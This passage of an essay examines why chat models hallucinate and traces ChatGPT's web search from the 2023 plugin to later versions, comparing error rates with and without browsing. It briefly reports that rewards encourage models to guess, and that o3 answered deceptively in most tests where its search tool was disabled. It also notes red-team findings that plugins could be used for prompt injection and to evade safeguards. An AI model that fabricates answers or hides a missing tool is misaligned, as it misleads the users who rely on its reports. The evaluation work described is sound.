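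This supports Schulman's account of the cause. But it weakens Goldberg's conclusion that developers must use reinforcement learning, because a developer who can find the unfamiliar examples can relabel them and keep training the model to copy human answers. In a 2024 experiment that Kalai and colleagues cite, Gekhman and others found that training on new facts can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. If so, a model trained to copy human answers could hallucinate less than the original model even though it has begun to learn to guess.

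### Where false answers start and why they survive

Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which several OpenAI researchers helped write, offers another way to test Schulman's argument. It examines why a model makes things up even before anyone trains it to answer questions, and why later training fails to stop this.

For the first part, they compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether one is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. A statement counts as one the model accepts if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

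$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is how often the model writes errors, err_judge is how often it misjudges statements in the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in its training text.

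A model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold for accepting a date is 1/364, and the model rejects them all. It is right to reject the false dates and wrong to reject the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_judge is 0.5, and δ is 0 because the model accepts nothing. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This is consistent with a model that picks dates at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

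A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would not match its training text, in which people mostly state birthdays instead of declining to, so δ would be large. Standard training on text keeps δ small, which leads to errors. Later training doesn't have to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. Schulman was therefore right that, in principle, a developer can stop a model from making things up without giving it the web.

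In practice, the rewards often favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models. Nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a scale on which "I don't know" could still score below an answer containing hallucinations. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. This is the same rule as in the example above: a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3. (Their paper prints 2 for that case, which is a slip.)

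OpenAI trained ChatGPT using RLHF, with a reward model based on contractors' rankings of answers and without a penalty of this sort. Schulman acknowledged in his lecture that such a model is a poor measure of how much better or more correct one answer is than another. He also said that this kind of training relies on what sounds convincing, and that the people ranking answers may lack the information to check them.

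As an invented example of how that can reward guessing, suppose contractors notice 40% of wrong answers, and prefer a definite answer to "I don't know" unless they notice a mistake. They would then prefer a guessed birthday with a 1% chance of being right to "I don't know" about 60% of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6). Reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to guess.

GPT-4 shows some sign of this problem. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, according to OpenAI charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Choosing among four options differs from answering freely, and the first ChatGPT used a different model. Still, the charts show that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically improve calibration, and its effect depends on what the developer rewards.

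Browsing would not have removed the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues say their argument about grading also applies to models that search. If a search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know". Search also does little to prevent mistakes that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### What OpenAI admitted at launch

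OpenAI published the core of Schulman's argument on the day it released ChatGPT, five months before his lecture. The announcement warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect or nonsensical answers. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
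- Copying human answers misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the human knows.

The early date makes it unlikely that Schulman came up with the argument afterwards to justify the release. But OpenAI offered these points to explain why false answers would persist, not to justify doing without browsing. Nobody involved seems to have claimed publicly that better training made the web unnecessary.

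OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the user reworded the question. The model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, even though Schulman had given clarifying questions as one reason for building a chat assistant.

OpenAI also reported progress. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be here. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the modern country. WebGPT, which had a browser, had often accepted false premises like this one. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT caught such errors, but it does show a gain in truthfulness without search.

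The announcement did not list the lack of web access or the knowledge cutoff among ChatGPT's limitations, although ChatGPT had little information about events after 2021.

### What better training could not supply

Rewarding honesty about uncertainty can turn a wrong answer into "I don't know", but not into a right answer if the fact isn't in the weights. In the three-question example, the best possible score on the researcher's birthday without search is 0. A model that searched and found the right date nine times out of ten would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, before any deduction for the search.

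In a small test of this kind in May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and each made up a title and got the year wrong. This is one question about one person, but it shows that two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, chat assistants still invented details they could have looked up.

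Facts that change after the cutoff are harder still, because the model can give an outdated answer with high confidence. Text from 2021 repeatedly names Boris Johnson as British prime minister, but Rishi Sunak held the office when ChatGPT came out. A developer can train the model to warn that its information may be out of date, as OpenAI had done for current events with its instruction-following models. The user then gets an honest answer but still has to look up the current prime minister.

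An assistant without browsing also has no pages to cite. It may name a book or give a web address from memory, but these can be hallucinated. Users therefore have to check its answers from scratch, and so do the people who train the model, who don't have the citations that WebGPT's labelers relied on. This made the first problem on OpenAI's list, the lack of a source of truth, harder to solve.

In the invented birthday comparison, if references helped contractors notice 90% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the guess would beat "I don't know" about 11% of the time instead of 60%, and training would discourage guessing. The real benefit would probably be smaller because references can also mislead contractors, as WebGPT's developers warned.

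Schulman treated retrieval and better training as complementary. In the recording of his lecture posted by UC Berkeley's computer science department, he turns from uncertainty and rewards to retrieval, citations and browsing after about half an hour, and spends some 13 minutes on them. By the time of the lecture, OpenAI was already testing a browsing plugin for ChatGPT. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, its head of product, Nick Turley, told The Verge that it still had a long way to go in becoming more accurate and better at citing its sources.

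## How web search came back to ChatGPT

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser on March 23, 2023, less than four months after releasing the chatbot without one. It withdrew browsing in July, restored it in September, and in 2024 replaced it with a feature called ChatGPT search. WebGPT had already shown that a model could browse usefully, but a product also has to answer quickly and affordably, and to draw on pages whose owners may object. Those demands explain much of the feature's later history.

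The main versions differed in who decided to search, how much the model read and how it showed its sources:

| Version | Who decides to search | What the model reads | How it shows sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, 2023 | The model, but until November only if the user picks the browsing version | Bing results and the pages it clicks on | Links in the answer |
| ChatGPT search, October 2024 | The model, or the user by clicking an icon | Results from outside search providers, plus material from partners | Links in the answer and a sidebar of sources |
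| Deep research, February 2025 | The user, for one question at a time | Hundreds of sources | Citations to specific passages, and a sidebar of steps and sources |
| ChatGPT search, late 2026 | The model, or the user by selecting Search | Results of one or more queries, often with follow-ups | Citations that open the page, and a list of sources |

### The browsing plugin

Plugins were tools that ChatGPT could use while answering. Companies such as Expedia and Wolfram built some of them, and OpenAI built the browser. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, named WebGPT as a motivation and listed Hilton and Schulman among the contributors.

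Like WebGPT, the plugin used a text-only browser, searched through Bing and cited its sources. It could send only GET requests, which ask a website for a page, so it couldn't submit forms. OpenAI said this limit reduced some safety risks but did not eliminate them. WebGPT's developers had relied on a similar limit.

WebGPT browsed for every question, whereas OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the plugin as a model that "knows when and how to browse the internet". This early form of adaptive search applied only after a user had chosen the browsing version.

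Site owners could also limit the browser's access. The browser identified itself to websites as ChatGPT-User and followed robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors should not access. If a site blocked the browser, the user might see a "click failed" message.

According to OpenAI, users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch. The announcement shows ChatGPT looking up the latest Oscars and writing a poem about them. Without the browser, it would have replied that its training data did not cover the event. OpenAI also hoped that being able to follow a model's research step by step would help people supervise more capable models. Hilton had the same longer-term aim for WebGPT.

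Nakano and colleagues had called for a higher burden of proof before stronger models got web access. Before releasing the plugins, OpenAI had testers attack them. The testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains instructions for it to follow. OpenAI added safeguards and first released the plugins to a small group from a waitlist, but it did not set a threshold in its announcement for how much evidence of safety is enough.

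Tech Newsday's *OpenAI launches web plugins for ChatGPT* warned that WebGPT had quoted unreliable sources and picked evidence that users would find convincing. WebGPT's developers reported the first problem but had only suggestive evidence of the second.

### Withdrawn over paywalled articles

On May 12, 2023, OpenAI began offering browsing as a beta to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan. Later that month it let users click the model's search queries to inspect them, and in June it added browsing to the mobile app.

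OpenAI switched browsing off on July 3, after 52 days. It explained that ChatGPT might supply the full text of a web page if a user asked for it, and said it wanted to "do right by content owners". Users had discovered that they could get paywalled articles this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification*.

The problem here was that ChatGPT could copy paywalled articles, which publishers object to even when the copy is perfect. A model without a browser can still reproduce text it has memorized, but it can't fetch this morning's article on request.

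The Decoder called OpenAI's reasoning clumsy. Many tools for getting around paywalls already existed, and publishers also earn money from pages that anyone can read. If people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting those pages, publishers could lose far more than they do to a few leaked articles. On this view, OpenAI acted mainly to protect its reputation, because evading a paywall, unlike summarizing a free page, breaks an obvious rule.

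The Decoder gave no traffic figures to support this, but its distinction matters for what OpenAI did later. A developer can stop a model from copying whole articles and still leave readers with little reason to visit the original site. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem in March, when it asked for ideas for sending traffic back to sources.

### Slower and less reliable than a search engine

Browsing returned for Plus subscribers on September 27, 2023, after an 86-day absence. It left beta on October 17, but users still had to choose "Browse with Bing" from a menu under GPT-4. Otherwise, answers came from the model's weights. In November, OpenAI built browsing into the default GPT-4 mode, and the model began to trigger it automatically.

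The restored browser limited its use of publishers' text more strictly, which made it somewhat less useful. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new browsing feature is worse than search engines* found in tests that ChatGPT summarized pages in at most 100 words and refused requests for longer quotations, even from Wikipedia, which allows copying. It could not summarize pages from the New York Times and other sites that blocked it.

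ChatGPT also missed facts on pages it could open. The reviewer asked how long Hurricane Walaka had stayed at peak intensity. The Wikipedia article gives the duration as six hours, but ChatGPT replied that the article did not include this.

The Decoder argued that a search engine usually shows a passage in the source's own words, while ChatGPT rewrites it and may introduce a mistake. A careful reader has to open the source anyway, so the summary saves little work. Its reviewer had read hundreds of AI summaries of their own articles and estimated, without a controlled test, that about 20% missed the point or left out something important. The estimate is still useful because journalists are well placed to judge summaries of their own work.

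According to the review, browsing was also slow, and users had little control over which sites ChatGPT chose. The review acknowledged that search engines have faults too, including advertising and spam, but ChatGPT was drawing on the same web through Bing.

Lazzaro (2023) had similar doubts in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again*. Links to sources do not guarantee accuracy, since a chatbot can misattribute a claim, as Google's Bard had recently done when a journalist used it to search his own email. Lazzaro concluded that users would need to check both the claims and the sources, and asked whether this was a better way to search.

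### ChatGPT search

OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on October 31, 2024, after testing a separate prototype called SearchGPT. The company said in *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) that ChatGPT would search automatically depending on the question, and users could also click an icon to make it search.

For ChatGPT's search feature, OpenAI further trained GPT-4o, partly on text produced by o1-preview, a model designed to reason at length before answering. Partners provided data on subjects such as weather, sports and stocks, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that ChatGPT might also send queries to outside search providers such as Bing.

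Paying users got search first. OpenAI extended it to everyone with an account on December 16, 2024, and to people without one on February 5, 2025. OpenAI had already given free users limited use of GPT-4o with browsing in May 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch.

This time OpenAI involved publishers from the start. It named 14 as partners, including the Financial Times, Le Monde and News Corp, but its announcement did not give the terms. *Openai chatgpt live web search searchgpt* (2024) reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry promised that its crawler, the program that collects pages for search, would not get past paywalls and that any publisher could block it. Partners would have more control over how their material appeared but not automatically rank higher.

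Publishers could also keep their work out of OpenAI's training data and still appear in search results, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a search engine, aims directly at Google*. They could therefore let a model look up and link to their articles without letting it store them in its weights.

These measures dealt with paywalls and permission, but not with lost visits. The Associated Press, itself an OpenAI partner, wrote in *ChatGPT will now work as a search engine* (2024) that the launch could affect traffic to news sites. A reader who is satisfied with ChatGPT's answer has little reason to click the link. A publisher that blocks the crawler keeps its text out of the answer, but also gives up the chance of a link.

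### Deep research

On February 2, 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a slower form of web search. The user selects it for a particular question, and the model spends 5 to 30 minutes searching, reading and adjusting its search before it writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it can draw on hundreds of sources.

Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* describes one such request, about what linked social networks could offer news publishers. The model began with questions about which kind of publisher the report should address and how technical it should be. It showed some of the sites it was visiting as it worked, and produced a 4,955-word report after five minutes.

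OpenAI called deep research "very compute intensive" and at first limited Pro subscribers to 100 queries a month. In April 2025 it raised the monthly limit to 250 for Pro and 25 for Plus, and gave free users 5. It could raise the limits because a cheaper model took over once users reached their limit for the full version.

The extra computing improved results in OpenAI's internal tests on expert-level tasks, where the model succeeded more often when it could make more searches and other tool calls. But OpenAI also warned that deep research could make up facts, had trouble telling rumors from authoritative information, and often failed to convey how uncertain its claims were. The reliability problem that critics raised in 2023 remained even though the model read more pages.

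### What each search costs

One cent per web search, OpenAI's price for developers, is small for one question but not for a service of ChatGPT's size. In September 2025, OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at more than 700 million a week. If each of them triggered one search a week, the cost at that price would be

$$700{,}000{,}000 \times \$0.01 = \$7 \text{ million a week},$$

or about $364 million a year. OpenAI's own cost per search is probably lower than the price it charges, but many users would search more than once. Answering from weights avoids this expense entirely.

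OpenAI's usage limits also suggest search costs noticeably more than plain chat. In August 2026 the company announced unlimited text chats for free users, subject to safeguards against abuse, but kept limits on files, images and other tools. Web searches count towards usage limits, according to its help page.

OpenAI has also reduced its dependence on a single supplier. Browsing relied on Bing in 2023. By September 2026, ChatGPT was using OpenAI's own web index and at least eight outside providers, according to *ChatGPT search result providers*, an investigation by the company Peec AI of the data ChatGPT's servers send. Some of those providers apparently collect results from Google.

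Web pages also take up room in the model's context. A closed-book question may take only 20 or 30 tokens, while 200 web pages of 1,500 tokens each would take 300,000, more than twice the 128,000 tokens of input that ChatGPT's Thinking mode accepted in February 2026. A model that reads this much has to discard text or keep notes as it goes, as WebGPT did with its quotations.

### How ChatGPT decides to search at the end of 2026

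From April 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models could search while working out an answer, and OpenAI had trained them in when and how to use such tools. In June 2025, ChatGPT search became able to run several searches for one difficult question. In OpenAI's developer tools, reasoning models can also search repeatedly, while other models do simple searches, according to tidyverse's programming guide *openai_tool_web_search*.

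By late 2026, ChatGPT may search automatically if a question would benefit from current information. Users can also select Search themselves, or ask for an existing answer again with web results. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein:

1. ChatGPT rewrites the question as a short query, such as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and sends it to a search provider.
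2. It reviews the results.
3. It may then send a narrower query based on what it found, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025".

The rewritten query can include things the user did not type. If ChatGPT's memory feature has stored that someone is vegan and lives in San Francisco, ChatGPT may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for good vegan restaurants in that city.

OpenAI has also tried to shorten the wait. Since April 2026, a feature called Fast answers has responded quickly to common questions when ChatGPT has "a high-confidence answer ready". In October, GPT-6 began writing its answer while still thinking or using tools, adding findings as they came in. The search takes just as long, but the user can start reading sooner. The opening of such an answer may rest on stored knowledge that the search later contradicts.

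Later versions addressed several complaints from 2023. Users no longer have to pick a browsing version, and since February 2026 they can restrict deep research to sites they trust. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said in PPC Land's *ChatGPT search expands to free users globally as OpenAI enhances capabilities* that search had also become faster, but he gave no figures there.

In September 2025, OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations in search answers, again without figures. It still warns that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open the source to check that it supports the answer. The Decoder's main objection in 2023 was that readers would have to check sources this way.

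Some users may prefer to use ChatGPT without live browsing. In June 2026 OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to everyone with an account. It turns off browsing, among other features, to reduce the risk that a prompt injection makes ChatGPT leak private data.

### Rejected or postponed?

The speed of the return suggests that OpenAI had postponed browsing in 2022. It announced the browsing plugin within four months of ChatGPT's release, with a design close to WebGPT's and some of the same people involved. Staff had been planning to combine GPT-4 with browsing before ChatGPT came out, and Schulman said at the time that he expected retrieval to be important. ChatGPT's unexpected popularity may have sped up the work by creating millions of users who could ask for the feature, but the plans predated it.

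However, OpenAI abandoned WebGPT's practice of browsing for every question. At first, ChatGPT answered from its weights unless the user picked the browsing version. Since November 2023, the model has usually decided whether to browse when users have web access. OpenAI has also kept investing in stored knowledge. When it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said the model's new knowledge cutoff of August 2025 made answers more accurate even before any web search.

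## Current models tested with and without web access

The simplest way to measure what web access adds is to ask one model the same questions with and without it. WebGPT's developers made roughly this comparison in 2021 and found that browsing removed about a quarter of GPT-3's errors on quiz questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives detailed figures for a more recent model.

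OpenAI had reason to test its models both with and without web access, because ChatGPT browses by default but many developers who build on the models send requests without a browsing tool. The company therefore trained GPT-5 to browse well and to hallucinate less when it relies on stored knowledge.

### GPT-5 with the browser on and off

OpenAI took its prompts from two public test sets. LongFact contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific things, such as a person or place, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. Most of this material is easy to find online. OpenAI's account of the test does not include the number of prompts used.

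OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 graded the answers. It first listed every relevant factual claim in an answer. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The error rate is the share of claims that were wrong.

OpenAI published the results in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Each cell in the table gives the error rate without web access, followed by the rate with it. All five models reason before they answer. "Mini" and "nano" are smaller versions of GPT-5.

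| Model | Broad concepts | Particular things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

When gpt-5-thinking wrote biographies, 37 of every 1,000 claims were wrong without web access, compared with 10 with it. Browsing reduced the error rate by 73%.

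Someone who reads a whole biography will meet errors more often than these rates suggest. Suppose a biography contains 30 claims (an invented number) and each has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - e)^{30}.$$

Browsing would reduce the number of biographies containing an error from about 68 in 100 (*e* = 3.7%) to about 26 in 100 (*e* = 1.0%), a drop of 62%. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that confuses two people gets many details wrong at once, so both counts are likely too high.

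Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors for o3 and all three GPT-5 models, and 86% for o4-mini. On particular things it removed between 35% and 57%. On broad concepts it removed 36% at best, and o4-mini made more errors with the web than without it. Biographies probably benefited more because they contain more long-tail facts, such as dates and job titles. OpenAI gives no margins of error, and some of the differences between rates near 1% could be due to chance.

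The choice of model mattered about as much as web access. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% of claims wrong without web access, while o3 got 5.7% wrong with it. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, got 5.6% wrong without web access, and o3 roughly matched that only when it could use the web.

The grading may slightly overstate accuracy in the browsing condition. If GPT-5 copied a mistake from a popular page and o3 then found the same page, o3 would have marked the claim as true.

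### Fewer errors or fewer attempts

An error rate per claim does not account for how much a model writes. A model could score well on FActScore by writing two safe sentences about each person, and OpenAI did not report the number of claims per biography.

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares answers from gpt-5-thinking and o3 in real ChatGPT conversations. Answers from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average, and answers from o3 contained 7.7. The share of incorrect claims was 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 4.8% and 22.0%. The answers from gpt-5-thinking were only slightly less informative, which can't explain most of the drop in errors. An automatic grader judged the individual claims, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with 75% of them. OpenAI examined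 the disagreements and concluded that the grader usually caught more errors than the people did.

There is no equivalent chart with browsing off. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong in conversations but at most 1.0% wrong on LongFact and FActScore, which suggests that the public test sets are easier than real use.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, counts refusals directly. It contains about 4,000 questions with short answers, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Its developers wanted questions with a single answer that would not change over time. The question writers had to supply a web page that supported the answer, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. The developers kept only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once in several attempts. The questions are therefore deliberately hard to answer from memory,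 but people have already found every answer online.

The GPT-5 system card gives SimpleQA results without web access. In the table, the questions a model declined are those that remain after subtracting its right and wrong answers. The name gpt-5-main refers to the faster GPT-5 model, which doesn't reason before answering.

| Model, without the web | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
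|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 65% fewer wrong answers than o4-mini but also slightly fewer right ones. It made fewer errors because it declined half of the questions. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of gpt-5-thinking and o3. Of the six wrong answers per 100 that gpt-5-thinking avoided, five became refusals and one became a right answer.

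How much a refusal is worth depends on the scoring. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking would score 55 − 3 × 40 = −65 on 100 questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 3 × 26 = −56, which is better, even though it knows far less. Both would do worse than a program that always declined and scored 0. (OpenAI didn't tell the models about any such penalty, so they had no reason to be that cautious.)

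SimpleQA's own summary score, F1, is gentler. It is the harmonic mean of two shares, right answers among all questions and right answers among those attempted, and it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right answers}}{\text{questions asked} + \text{questions attempted}}.$$

This gives gpt-5-thinking-mini 2 × 22 ÷ (100 + 48), or 30%, and o4-mini 2 × 24 ÷ (100 + 99), or 24%. Declining to answer raises the score only modestly, and a model that always declines scores 0.

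Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in SimpleQA's key, near-duplicate questions and an uneven choice of topics. For *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut the set to 1,000 questions and improved the instructions for the automatic grader. Like the original, the new version tests only memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on it in September 2025, at 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5.

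SimpleQA is much easier for models that can search the web. When OpenAI launched the test, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly from memory and 61% incorrectly. In March 2025, OpenAI's *New Tools for Building Agents* reported 90% correct for a version of GPT-4o trained to search, so the share of wrong answers fell to at most 10%. Part of the gain may come from the extra training, since the two versions are not quite the same model.

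A model that searches the web can also find the test's published answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han et al., 2025) found that, on SimpleQA and two other tests, models reached a copy of the dataset for about 3% of questions, which is too few to explain a gain of 52 points.

### Thinner figures for newer models

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate under 1% with browsing in each of five fields, including law, finance and current news. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which cites Mashable, gives the model an average rate of 10.9%, apparently without browsing, down from 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5.

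GPT-5.2's reported error rates of 10.9% without browsing and under 1% with it can't be used to measure the effect of browsing. The two figures may cover different prompts, and one may count faulty claims while the other counts faulty answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* states that rates per claim are far lower than rates per answer. It also reports that, with search on, answers with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1.

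For GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, OpenAI did publish results for both conditions, but only as improvements over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports the following reductions in hallucination rates:

| Test | With the web | Without the web |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes subjects, such as medicine, law and finance | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations in which users had reported a factual error | 22.5% | 9.6% |

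Without the starting error rates, nobody can work out how many errors web access removes, but the figures do show that the relative advantage of web access grew. If the earlier models made half as many errors with the web as without it, GPT-5.3 Instant would make 46% as many on the high-stakes test (0.5 × 0.732 ÷ 0.803) and 43% as many on the conversations with reported errors.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a paper from Google, describes separate tests for questions answered from memory (Parametric) and questions answered with a search tool (Search). Two other tests measure whether a model sticks to a supplied document and whether it describes images accurately. The competition platform Kaggle runs all four tests and keeps some prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini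 2.5 Pro on Parametric and 55% fewer on Search.

The FACTS Parametric and Search tests use different questions, so the gap between a model's scores on them doesn't measure how much search helps. The overall FACTS Score doesn't show the gap, because it averages all four tests. A model with 80% on Parametric and 60% on Search would get the same overall score as a model with the reverse, if they did equally well on the other two tests.

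Up to early 2026, scores for newer models at both companies were rising faster with web access than without it. If better stored knowledge were making search redundant, one would expect the scores without web access to rise faster.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe hallucination tests only on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and neither compares results with and without web access. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 on these conversations, but warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use because of this selection.

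Nearly all of these figures come from companies testing their own models, often with another of their own models as the grader. An outside group could rerun the GPT-5 comparison on a current model fairly cheaply, and the result would be more informative than another score for a model answering from memory alone.

### Questions that memory cannot settle

SimpleQA can't measure how well a model handles news, because its answers are not supposed to change. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant announcement includes an example that needs current information, in which a user asks about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers, while GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, from the previous offseason.

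The 2025–26 offseason began after GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI presents the exchange as an example of better web use but doesn't say whether GPT-5.2 Instant searched. Either it didn't search when it should have, or it searched and still gave last year's answer.

Models also struggle to recall exact references to research papers from memory. When GPT-5 wrote about scientific literature without internet access, it got 39% of its citations wrong, according to a Nature article quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. It still fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o.

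BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but very hard to find. One example asks for a paper from a particular conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a proposed answer takes a few minutes, but finding it could mean going through thousands of papers and looking up their authors. People who tried BrowseComp questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours.

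Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *BrowseComp* that GPT-4o got 0.6% of the benchmark's questions right without browsing and 1.9% with it. On SimpleQA, search had raised GPT-4o's score by about 52 points. BrowseComp questions take many queries, rather than the one good query that usually answers a SimpleQA question, and the model has to notice when a line of search is failing and try another. OpenAI trained its deep research model for long searches, and it got 51.5% on BrowseComp. The reasoning model o1 got 9.9% without browsing, presumably by working out which well-known candidates fit the clues.

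The 2025 scores are old by now. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes its September 2026 model as state of the art at browsing. The scores are still useful because they separate access to the web from skill in using it, and GPT-4o gained almost nothing from access alone.

Tests without web access measure honesty as well as memory, because if a question needs the web and the search tool is down, the best a model can do is admit it. OpenAI tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking by disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases, for instance by making up an answer, and gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

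### A small model that looks everything up

If search can supply the facts, a developer might not need a large model. DeepMind's RETRO was an early test of this idea. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens*, connected a model with 7.5 billion parameters to a database of 2 trillion tokens. The system split its text into chunks of 64 tokens, retrieved similar chunks from the database, and used them to help predict the next words. RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Some of its advantage came from test passages that overlapped with the database, but it also improved on passages that didn't.

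Meta's Atlas applied the idea to answering questions. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) report that the model, with 11 billion parameters and only 64 training examples, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions. That was about 3 points more than Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and answered from memory.

OpenAI's GPT-5 figures allow a similar comparison for more recent models. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, but the SimpleQA results show that the smaller ones store much less knowledge. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly, mini 22% and nano 11%. The next table compares the two smaller models with browsing to the large one without it.

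| Share of claims that were wrong | Broad concepts | Particular things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, from memory | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, with the web | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano, with the web | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

With web access, mini did better on all three tests than the large model did without it, and nano did better on two. When both could browse, mini did as well as the large model. For questions of this kind, most of the large model's extra stored knowledge made no difference to the error rate once a browser was available. The smaller models may have written shorter or more cautious answers, though, which the published figures can't rule out.

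SimpleQA results show the same pattern and don't have that problem, because the benchmark measures correct answers. Without web access, GPT-4o got 38% and the smaller GPT-4o mini got about 9%. OpenAI's search versions of the two models got 90% and 88%, so search narrowed the gap from about 29 points to 2.

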